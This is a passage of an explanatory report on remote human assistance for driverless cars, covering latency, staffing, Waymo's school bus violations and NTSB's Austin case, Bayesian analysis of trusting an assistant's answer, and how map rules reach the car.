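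The Austin case, in which the car accepted a wrong answer about a school bus, fits this explanation. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) uses it to cast doubt on the whole industry's assurances. One incident at one company can't show how the other six companies' software would behave, but any car that relies on a person to interpret a scene has the same difficulty. Waymo's promise is narrower than the general assurance. McNamara writes that the car is designed to refuse unsafe *path* suggestions and that Waymo confirms this for every software release, but a false fact about a signal is a different kind of input.

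### How far does the car travel in the meantime?

The time between a request and its answer includes latency, which is the time a message spends in transit, and the time an assistant needs to receive the request, look at the scene and respond. In February, Waymo put its median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. It gives the total time only as "a matter of seconds", so the five seconds of thinking time in the table are an assumption.

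| Speed of the car | Distance in 250 ms (one way, from abroad) | Distance in 500 ms (there and back) | Distance in 5 seconds of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 4.5 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 m | 2.2 m | 22 m |
| 35 mph | 3.9 m | 7.8 m | 78 m |
| 65 mph | 7.3 m | 14.5 m | 145 m |

At 35 mph, the car travels about 86 metres before it receives the answer, more than nine-tenths of it while the assistant is thinking. If a complex scene takes her 30 seconds, as Koopman thinks it might, the car would cover 470 metres in that time. In practice it will usually have slowed down or stopped. Motional writes that its exchanges typically take place when the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly.

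A remote assistant therefore cannot prevent a sudden collision. If a child steps into the road 20 metres in front of a car doing 35 mph, the car must start braking within about 0.2 seconds to avoid hitting the child, because it needs about 17 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road. By then, the picture of the child would barely have reached Michigan and would not yet have reached the Philippines. No improvement in the network would change this, because a person also needs time to react. McNamara writes that requests for assistance aren't designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. After a collision, an alert should reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds so that they can confirm what happened, but the car is designed to pull over either way.

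Delay also matters for a stopped car, because the assistant's answer can go out of date. Cones and fallen trees stay put, so a five-second-old picture of them is nearly as good as a live one. But a police officer's hand or the stop arm of a school bus can move just after the assistant looks. The car would then have to detect the change itself, which is hard if it requested help because it couldn't interpret the signal.

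### Does it matter that some assistants are in the Philippines?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed the Philippine centres at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026), he said the workers guide the cars but do not drive them, and he had no precise figures on how many workers were abroad. Senator Markey called the arrangement a safety issue and mentioned delayed information, unfamiliarity with American roads and cybersecurity.

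On delay, McNamara replied that physical distance matters much less than network distance, since Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey answered that Waymo's own figures undermine this, because the latency from abroad is two-thirds higher. Distance alone does account for at least 40 of the 100 extra milliseconds, since light in a glass fibre takes about 56 milliseconds to get from San Francisco to Manila and about 17 to Michigan. But at 35 mph, a car travels only about three metres further because of the extra latency in a round trip, compared with 78 metres while an assistant thinks for five seconds. An assistant in Manila who answers half a second faster than one in Michigan more than makes up for the delay.

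The senator's staff also cite research indicating that a latency of 300 milliseconds could make remote *driving* dangerous. They acknowledge that no research has identified a dangerous level for remote assistance. The 300-millisecond figure is therefore of little use in judging Waymo's assistants, though it is relevant to Tesla, whose staff can drive its cars remotely.

A better objection to Waymo's latency figures is that they are medians, so half of all messages take longer. Waymo gave no worst case, although the senator had asked for one. At May Mobility, latency is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but reaches 500 milliseconds at worst. If Waymo's connections vary as much, the slowest messages from abroad would take about a second.

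It is harder to judge whether the assistants know American roads. Those in the Philippines must hold a licence recognised by the Philippine authorities, speak English at upper-intermediate level and complete training in local road rules. The senator's staff argue that this cannot replace an American driving test. However, traffic rules also differ between American states, so an Arizona licence doesn't prove that its holder knows the law in Texas. The most useful evidence would be the error rates of assistants in the two countries on the same types of question, which Waymo hasn't disclosed.

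The security objection concerns what assistants can see as well as what they can do. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Missy Cummings warns that few people have considered what it means for remote workers to watch live footage of Washington. Waymo's spokesman replied that the car can reject any guidance it classifies as unsafe. That may protect the car from hostile instructions, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the video.

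### Who is on duty?

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 cars. Roughly half were in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half were in two Philippine cities. The 70 included the Event Response Team, which works only from the United States and handles collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 were available for ordinary questions about cones and lanes.

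Seventy is the number of assistants on shift, but some later accounts, including Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, give it as the total Waymo employs. Filling 70 seats day and night takes nearly 300 people, each working 40 hours a week. Jalopnik also puts the fleet at over 3,800 vehicles. If 70 assistants were still on duty, each would now cover about 54 cars, but McNamara wrote in February that staffing would change with demand. At the end of August, Colorado Politics still listed the assistants' locations as the Philippines, Michigan and Arizona.

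Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses her certification at once and must take remedial training before she returns to live work. The company measures correctness and handling time. Motional likewise tracks how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request. Measuring speed is reasonable when a taxi is blocking a lane, but it may encourage an assistant to answer before she has rewound the video.

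Working hours differ between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night. May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies say they have a programme to manage fatigue, and no federal rule specifies which schedule is acceptable.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and confirmed that the programme's policies and practices follow the best practice of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body. The auditors also looked at whether the work counts as assistance or driving. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's own claims, but McNamara's summary of it contains no figure for how often assistants give wrong answers.

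### Seven companies compared

The table combines the companies' letters with the further answers on latency that they gave the senator's staff.

| Company | What a remote worker can do | Where they work | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst |
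| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, direct the car to move or stop | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | United States | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Waymo | Answer questions, close or choose a lane, propose a path; an unused tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
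| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forward or back, drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |

Six of the seven rely on remote assistance and differ mainly in who proposes the plan. Motional's car stops and sends a plan along with its request, so the agent often only has to approve it. This is quick, but a tired agent might approve a bad plan she would never have drawn herself. When a Waymo assistant has to propose a path, she works it out from the scene, which probably takes longer but requires her to form her own judgment.

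Motional's latency is probably uneven because the car has to send video, while the agent sends back only a short instruction. The car therefore receives her decision quickly, but she bases it on video that is already 300 milliseconds old.

Tesla is the exception because its operators can take the controls as a last resort. Before that, they can advise the car, change its waypoints, reboot its systems or nudge it a short distance forward or back. Direct control also requires a good enough connection and healthy vehicle systems. Tesla says direct control is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for somebody to reach it. The letter's answers conflict on whether operators can take control at 2 mph or less, or only from a standstill.

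The 10 mph limit reduces how far the car travels during any delay. If video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator and her command takes another 250 to return, a car at 10 mph moves 2.2 metres in that time, plus however far it travels while she reacts. That is tolerable on an empty shoulder but uncomfortable beside a pedestrian. Tesla gave the senator no latency figure, so nobody outside the company can work out the real distance.

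Waymo has a similar tool, which as of February it had never used outside training. If one of its cars stops partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, for a short distance and with the wheels at fixed angles. The tool fits awkwardly with McNamara's statement, in the same answer, that no human can start driving a Waymo car remotely. A person who starts the movement and determines where the wheels point is doing something close to driving, even at walking pace. Still, the tool seems sensible, since a car stuck in a motorway lane is in more danger than one that creeps two metres to the side.

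The comparison is also incomplete because remote workers may not be the only people helping. The senator's staff note that Motional's vehicles typically run with a human supervisor on board. Futurism cites an earlier report that Tesla appeared to have people following its driverless taxis in another car. A company with people in or near the car needs less from its remote staff, so its remote arrangements show little about how it would manage without those people nearby.

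### What did the companies withhold?

Senator Markey sent his 14 questions on 3 February 2026 and published the results on 31 March. In one question, he asked how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what share of them change the car's driving plan. None of the seven companies gave a figure.

Their reasons differ. Waymo called the data a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility added that companies don't measure these things the same way, so the numbers could be misleading. Cummings, quoted in Futurism, thinks the companies keep the frequency quiet because it would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

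May Mobility's point has some merit, because Waymo's total would include cleanliness checks, requests from cars that could have gone on alone and questions that the cars resolved before anyone replied. McNamara argues for these reasons that the raw number of requests is not material. But the senator had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the driving plan, which avoids most of these problems, and Waymo withheld that too. Outsiders therefore cannot check Waymo's claim that its cars resolve a vast majority of requests themselves. Even if the claim is true, the number of remaining requests could be large or small, depending on the total.

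The staffing figures don't show how often cars request help either. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 for each assistant on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could handle one request for every 2.8 miles driven. The true rate must be lower, because assistants take breaks and some are dealing with collisions, but it could be one request every 10 miles or one every 1,000. McNamara says only that requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

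The senator also asked for a description of every crash, near miss or disengagement in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question. Aurora repeated that its staff don't operate the trucks, while Zoox referred the senator to the crash reports it files with NHTSA. Those reports would not normally include a car that broke the law without hitting anything. Two weeks after Waymo's letter, federal accident investigators published their account of the wrong answer in Austin, the kind of event the senator had asked about.

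The senator's staff doubted that cars ignore dangerous advice. They also concluded that all the companies hide how often their assistants intervene, that only Waymo uses assistants overseas, and that only Waymo has a substantial share of assistants without an American licence. They found that latency varies so much that each company seems to have set its own safety threshold. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported the findings without adding independent data, so they rest on what the companies chose to disclose.

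The first conclusion is the best supported, since anyone can check the letters and see that the figure is missing. The fourth is weaker. The staff reason that a car that stops when it loses contact must depend on that contact, so they treat the companies' plans for a lost connection as an implicit admission that slow communication is dangerous. But a Level 4 car that can reach a safe place by itself needs contact only to continue its trip. Aurora, Nuro and Zoox say that their vehicles can do this, but none gave the senator test results.

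The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and announced a bill to set standards for the location and qualifications of remote assistants, for latency and for reporting. In its letters of 3 February, the office had noted that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), California has since passed a law, signed on 30 September, that from July 2028 will require remote *drivers* to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. If the state applies that rule only to people who drive, Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines, and Tesla's operators, who already work in the United States, would have to meet it.

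## Why did driverless cars pass stopped school buses, even after asking a person?

The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin worked in Novi, Michigan, so a rule that keeps such work in the United States would not have prevented the mistake. Better assistants alone would not have solved the problem either. Waymo cars had already been passing stopped school buses for months, and investigators have described a remote assistant being involved in only one case. Waymo attributes some of the other cases to a flaw in how its planner ranked its goals and has not publicly explained the rest.

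### What the driver must do and what the car must see

All 50 states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, but their laws differ for four-lane and divided roads (Education Week, 2026). Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires drivers coming from either direction to stop before they reach a school bus if its visual signals are on. They may not go again until the bus moves, its driver waves them on or the signals go off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* gives a simpler and safer rule, which is to wait until the bus moves.

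In Texas, oncoming drivers don't have to stop for a school bus if a median or barrier separates the two directions, but a turn lane down the middle doesn't count as a separation. In Ohio, oncoming drivers don't have to stop on any road with four or more lanes. Passing a stopped bus on the same kind of street can therefore be legal in one state and illegal in another, so the software must apply the local rule as well as interpret the bus correctly.

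A school bus's stop signals are harder to detect than the bus itself. The red lamps flash, so a single camera frame may show them unlit, and the software has to combine several frames. The stop arms swing out from the left side, where a van in the next lane can hide them. In the Atlanta case that prompted the federal inquiry, the Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right, so the bus itself would have hidden the stop arm at first. According to NHTSA, the car also drove past the crossing control arm, a bar at the front of the bus that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them.

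The signals also change while the car is approaching. On 3 December 2025 the regulator, NHTSA, sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which has questions about cars that pass while the stop arm is starting to extend, while children are getting on or off, and while loading is ending.

A driver has to stop even if no child is in sight, because the bus may be hiding a child who is about to cross. Cameras and lidar can't see through a bus either, which weakens one of Waymo's reassurances, that its sensors for detecting people kept working as the cars drove past.

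### From Atlanta to the recall

The Atlanta case of 22 September 2025 became known because a television station broadcast a video of it, but it was not the city's first. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the school district knew of six cases between May and 11 November, and that in the videos a Waymo car crosses a double yellow line at least three times.

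NHTSA opened its inquiry, PE25013, on 17 October. The Atlanta case also led the Austin school district to review its own recordings. An assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, but the stop-arm cameras had recorded several (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The district found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). In one, the car went by while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

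Most of the recorded violations are in Austin, partly because its school district looks for them. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. A city without such cameras could have as many violations without detecting any.

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and much of the fleet was using it by mid-September. The new predictions sometimes indicated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the planner moved the car on to clear the path.

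An assistant's answer could not have fixed this, because the planner prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release new software ahead of the normal schedule. All 3,067 cars listed on the recall form received the update between 5 and 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

The flaw explains only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the earliest from 25 September, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November, so at least seven had another cause. The first Atlanta cases also came months before the August software. Waymo says its engineers found the flaw while studying "increased rates" of such events, which implies that the cars were already passing school buses at some lower rate. Koopman had asked whether the problem was old or new, and on this evidence it was probably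 an old problem that the new software made worse.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts the explanation for another reason. In many of the videos, the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, and in at least one it stops only when it is almost past the bus. He also points out that a bus with its door open and its signals on isn't about to leave, so no car needs to clear its path. This doesn't contradict Waymo's account, because Waymo describes the flaw as a false prediction that the bus was about to leave. The videos in which the car doesn't visibly stop are harder to reconcile with that account.

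### The violations after the fix

On 5 November, the day the update began to go out, Waymo sent Austin a reassuring letter. The district counted five more violations in the following days, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These are weak evidence about whether the update worked, because some cars did not yet have it. The 20th citation, which Waymo had received by 1 December, is better evidence, because the district said it came after the company had declared the issue fixed, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

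Early in December the district's director of transportation let Waymo's engineers run tests with the district's buses in a parking lot. School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reports that Waymo updated its software again about two weeks later, but the violations continued. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* puts the number of violations at 24 as of 14 January 2026. It also reports that children were visible in seven of the 22 videos a local station had obtained. That same day, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its own inquiry on 23 January.

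Austin recorded 19 violations in about twelve and a half weeks before the November fix, or about one and a half a week. Between the fix and mid-January, schools were open for about five and a half weeks, and the district recorded about six more violations, or roughly one a week. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

Waymo's record looks much better after mid-January. Harris (2026) still put the Austin total at 25 in April, although at the autumn rate the district would have recorded a dozen or so more by then. Waymo hasn't said whether the improvement came from the December software, a later update or a change in how it handled questions about school buses.

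In November 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate, and the agency has not published the total number of incidents.

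The word "most" still implies a minimum total. Austin and Atlanta together reported 25 violations from before 17 November 2025. If NHTSA counted all of them, it must know of at least 26 later ones, for a total of at least 51. Austin's public record contains about six of the later violations, so the other 20 or more would have happened elsewhere or been reported to NHTSA without publicity, perhaps by Waymo.

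But the fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it was far longer and the fleet had grown. Weekly mileage figures from Waymo and NHTSA suggest that the cars drove very roughly five times as many term-time miles in the year after the fix as in the autumn before it. If the rate per mile had stayed the same, about five in every six incidents would have come afterwards. If only just over half did, the rate fell by about four-fifths, but if 95 per cent did, it nearly quadrupled. Either is possible until NHTSA releases the numbers.

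Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds, because schools were closed for the summer and the period includes only about 24 weeks of term. Waymo has said that its cars safely pass through "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. If that means 2,000, they had about 48,000 encounters without a citation, and by the rule of three the true citation rate is probably below one in 16,000 encounters. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer. If only one violation in ten leads to a citation, the upper bound on the violation rate rises to about one in 1,600 encounters.

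### What happened on 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 on a clear Monday morning, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no median, and the speed limit is 35 mph. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching in the left eastbound through-lane.

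NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened next. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the westbound lane beside it. Meanwhile, the Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past in the right eastbound lane. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

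The Waymo car had stopped correctly and would have obeyed the law if it had stayed there, but it asked for help and drove on after the assistant gave it a false answer. The November remedy could not have prevented this, because it changed how the planner ranks its goals and the error was in the information the car received. The assistant's knowledge of Texas law made no difference either, because the car asked only about what was visible.

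The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said "No". Glare may have contributed, because the car was facing east about half an hour after sunrise and low sun can wash out a flashing lamp. The wording of the question may have contributed too. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean either that it was some other bus or that its lights were off. The traffic may also have misled the assistant, since four drivers had gone past without stopping, which most drivers don't do when a bus is loading.

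All this is preliminary, and NTSB's account was still labeled that way in September 2026. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which means 2027 or early 2028. The investigators will also examine the other Austin cases. Nobody has yet published how many of those cases involved a remote assistant. NHTSA had asked Waymo for that number in December, along with the criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide that the car may pass.

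### How much should one "No" count?

Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one accepted a wrong answer about a bus it had already stopped for. I use invented numbers here to show how much doubt should have remained. Suppose the car calculates a 90 per cent chance that the signals are active, and assistants say "No" wrongly for 2 per cent of buses with active signals and correctly for 98 per cent of buses whose signals are off.

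In 1,000 such scenes, 900 buses have active signals and 100 do not. The assistants say "No" to 18 of the 900 and to 98 of the 100, which makes 116 in all. The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is therefore 18/116, or 15.5 per cent. This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(active | "No") = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.155

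The assistant in this example is right 98 times in 100, but about one in six of its "No" answers is wrong. The car asks mostly about buses that really are loading, and "No" is correct only for the few whose signals are off, so even a small error rate makes a sizable share of the "No" answers wrong.

A car that acted on the more likely state of the signals would now drive on. That might be reasonable with cones on an empty road, where a mistake would do little harm. With a school bus, the car needs to be far more certain. Under the invented penalties used earlier for deciding whether to act, wait or ask, it should go only if the chance of a violation is below 0.3 per cent. The chance here is 15.5 per cent, so a cautious car should wait or ask someone else.

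| Car's estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After a second, independent "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 66.9% | 4.0% |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if the two assistants' mistakes were unrelated. But two people who look at the same picture with the same glare will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the second "No" would leave the chance at 15.5 per cent.

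Asking a person is still useful when no single answer is enough to release the car, because some school buses are parked, and a car that waited for every one of them to drive away could block a street all afternoon. The car could avoid this by waiting first and asking later. A loading bus usually leaves within a minute or so, so a longer delay is evidence that the bus is parked, and this evidence doesn't depend on the camera's view. Suppose that only 5 per cent of loading stops last longer than two minutes. A car that was 90 per cent sure at the start that a bus was loading should be only 31 per cent sure if the bus hasn't moved after two minutes. A "No" at that point lowers the chance to 0.9 per cent, and a second independent "No" takes it well below the limit.

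Waymo has not disclosed how its software combines its own estimate with an assistant's answer. The estimate made by the car on East Oltorf Street may have been far below 90 per cent. If so, accepting the answer was more reasonable, and the fault was in the car's perception. Or the estimate may have been close to 100 per cent, and the software may let any answer override it. Waymo could fix that second fault without improving the car's perception.

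### Are the cars better than people, or ten times worse?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had brought the cars to "a level better than human drivers" around school buses. He repeated the claim on 23 January 2026, eleven days after the East Oltorf Street case. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

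Waymo has published no data for its claim. It mentions in the recall report that its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but it gives neither that rate nor its own. The figures it usually offers in reply to criticism, such as twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, concern crashes rather than illegal passes. An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also covers crashes rather than illegal passes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers overall, but 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

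Human drivers set a low standard. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States, or over 200,000 each school day. But calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times drivers waited for a stopped bus.

Koopman and Harris both work from Austin's citations, and both divide by the number of vehicles:

| | Waymo's violations | Violations by everyone else | Result per vehicle |
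|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman | 24, by a fleet of 200 | About 7,000, in an area with 700,000 residents and about two cars per household | 12% against about 1% |
| Harris | 25, by a fleet of just over 100 | One for every 263 of the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin | 65 times worse |

The violations are nearly the same in both rows, so almost all of the gap between ten and 65 comes from the vehicle counts. Harris assumes half as many Waymo cars as Koopman does. He also counts every vehicle in greater Austin, including many that never drive where the district's buses run, which makes human drivers look better than they are. Koopman's smaller area is the more sensible choice.

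The violation counts are more reliable than the figures they are divided by, because the same cameras record Waymo cars and human drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how software picks out possible violations, staff at the camera company filter them, and the district's police decide which ones deserve a citation. Nothing in this procedure obviously favours either human drivers or Waymo.

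Counting per vehicle is unfair to Waymo, however, because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. Two million miles a week, spread over the 2,000 to 3,067 cars that NHTSA and Waymo counted in autumn 2025, is 650 to 1,000 miles per car. An average American car covers roughly 200. Per mile, then, Koopman's factor of ten falls to two or three, and Harris's 65 to roughly 13 to 20. The per-mile comparison is still imperfect, because robotaxis drive nearly all their miles on city streets, where the buses are, but also work late at night, when there are none.

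The best denominator would be the number of times a vehicle meets a school bus with its signals on. NHTSA asked Waymo for something close to that, the number of stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered. The bus cameras could supply the figure for human drivers if somebody counted the vehicles that stop as well as those that pass.

No public evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars were better than people in the autumn of 2025, and some suggests they were moderately worse. If Austin recorded no more than one violation in the two months or so after mid-January, the rate had fallen by about 90%. That would put the cars roughly level with human drivers even by Koopman's per-vehicle method, and ahead of them per mile. Peña's claim may have become true in Austin by the spring, some months after he first made it. NHTSA's unpublished count will show whether the same holds elsewhere.

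Koopman also argues that people are "more trainable" than a robotaxi, because an assistant chief of the district's police reported that about 98 per cent of drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive another. The figure can't support that conclusion. If only about 1 per cent of cars receive a citation in a semester, nearly all drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing from the first. Koopman also says that Waymo's cars went on committing the violation after the company announced a fix. This is stronger evidence, since one update changes the behaviour of the whole fleet.

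### Could Waymo have kept its cars away from the buses?

On 20 November 2025 the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating in its area from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. A standing ban like this is the only kind of instruction that doesn't depend on what the car or a human assistant sees. Four days later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to. According to the district, Waymo refused the district's request.

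Agreeing to the request would have been expensive because it covered more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, across a whole school district. Waymo could also argue that people who could not get a robotaxi would travel with human drivers, who crash more often and pass school buses too. That is a better argument for the service in general than for refusing this request, because Waymo had narrower measures available.

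Koopman lists several measures Waymo could have taken. It could have declared stopped school buses to be outside the cars' operating domain, put safety drivers on board during school hours, or routed its cars away from bus stops when buses use them. It could also have programmed the cars to treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lights seemed to show. That would have delayed the cars behind some parked buses, but on East Oltorf Street it would have kept the car where it had already stopped. The outside information needed for routing already existed, since school districts publish their stops with estimated times, and Austin's district has apparently had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

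## Can the car be told that a street is one-way, a lane closed or a turn illegal?

Waymo would have routed its cars away from bus stops in the same way that driverless cars are given most fixed traffic rules. The company stores the rule in a map, and the car plans its trip around it. This works well for a street that has been one-way for years, but much less well for a freeway lane that a road crew closed ten minutes ago. Waymo had to recall its cars twice in 2026 because they drove into closed freeway lanes.

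### How a road rule reaches the car

A car can get a traffic rule from its stored map or from the street. The map records where the lanes are, which way each one runs and which turns are legal from it. The car's cameras and lidar detect the signs, arrows and cones currently on the street. The operator can also change the map while the cars are driving, which alters the whole fleet's routes.

To choose a route, the software treats the map as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point can stand for a stretch of lane, and each link for a permitted move from one stretch to the next. Every link has a weight, usually the expected travel time, and the software looks for the chain of links to the destination with the lowest total weight. The operator can bar a left turn by deleting one link. Both streets stay open, and the software finds another way between them. The operator can also make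 a street one-way by deleting all the links in the barred direction, or close a lane by deleting all the links into it.

If a trip takes eight minutes with a left turn from Elm Street into Oak Street, and ten minutes going round the block, the ten-minute route becomes the fastest one left once the operator deletes the link for the turn. If the turn is illegal only from 7 to 9 a.m., the operator must instead give the link a timetable, and the software must check it against the time when the car will reach the junction. A car that sets off at 6:55 and would reach the junction at 7:02 has to go round the block.

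Deleting a link from the map doesn't help a car that has already passed its last chance to take another route, which on a freeway is the last exit before the closure. If a map change takes two minutes to reach the fleet, a car going 65 mph travels about 2.2 miles before receiving it. A car less than 2.2 miles from that exit when the lane closes will pass the exit before the change arrives, so it has to detect the closure itself.

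Deleting a link may also not be enough to keep the car out of a closed lane. The route is only a list of roads and lanes to follow, and the planner departs from it when something is in the way. Unless the planner is also barred from using the closed lane, the car could still swerve into it to avoid an obstacle.

### Keeping cars off flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. The car had already detected the danger, so a message telling it about the water would have added nothing.

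The same day, Waymo changed the maps and added weather-related controls for all 3,791 cars to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Three weeks later, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) still described the permanent remedy as under development.

A prohibition in the map works quickly because the car doesn't have to judge how deep the water is. But somebody has to predict where the water will be, and the prohibition closes dry roads along with flooded ones and can miss some flooded roads. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions covered only faster roads, so those floods may have been on streets still open to the cars.

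Planned events suit this method better than storms because their place and time are known in advance. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that San Francisco now uses geofences, which are boundaries drawn on the map, to keep robotaxis away from large events. An operator could also flag a whole district, for instance during a power cut.

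### What if the map and the street disagree?

A simple rule is to drive only where both the map and the street allow it. The car should stay out of a lane that has cones across it, even if the map shows the lane as open. It should also stay out of a lane that the map shows as closed, even if the lane looks clear, because a detour is better than a crash. The operator can give each closure an expiry time so that it doesn't stay on the map after the roadworks end, but the map will then reopen the lane on schedule even if the work is unfinished.

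Roadworks can make this rule impossible to follow. Where a crew has dug up one side of a street, the cones may lead traffic across the centre line into what is normally the oncoming lane. A car that obeyed both the cones and the map could not proceed, because its usual lane is coned off and the map marks the other as oncoming. To get through, the software has to give the cones priority over the map, and a car that misreads the cones may then drive into oncoming traffic.

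Even when the map doesn't settle the question, it affects how much the software should trust what it detects. Suppose that one stretch of freeway in 1,000 has a closure missing from the map. The software detects 95 per cent of these closures and wrongly detects one on 0.5 per cent of open stretches. In 100,000 stretches, it will correctly detect 95 closures and wrongly detect about 500, so only about 16 per cent of the closures it detects will be real.

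Now suppose that the operator has marked a planned closure on the map, and that such plans go ahead nine times in ten. If the software then detects a closure, the chance that the lane is closed is 99.9 per cent. If it detects nothing, the chance is still 31 per cent, which is a good reason to slow down. These chances are higher than before because the map shows where to expect a closure, although the sensors are the same.

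### Wrong-way driving and an illegal U-turn

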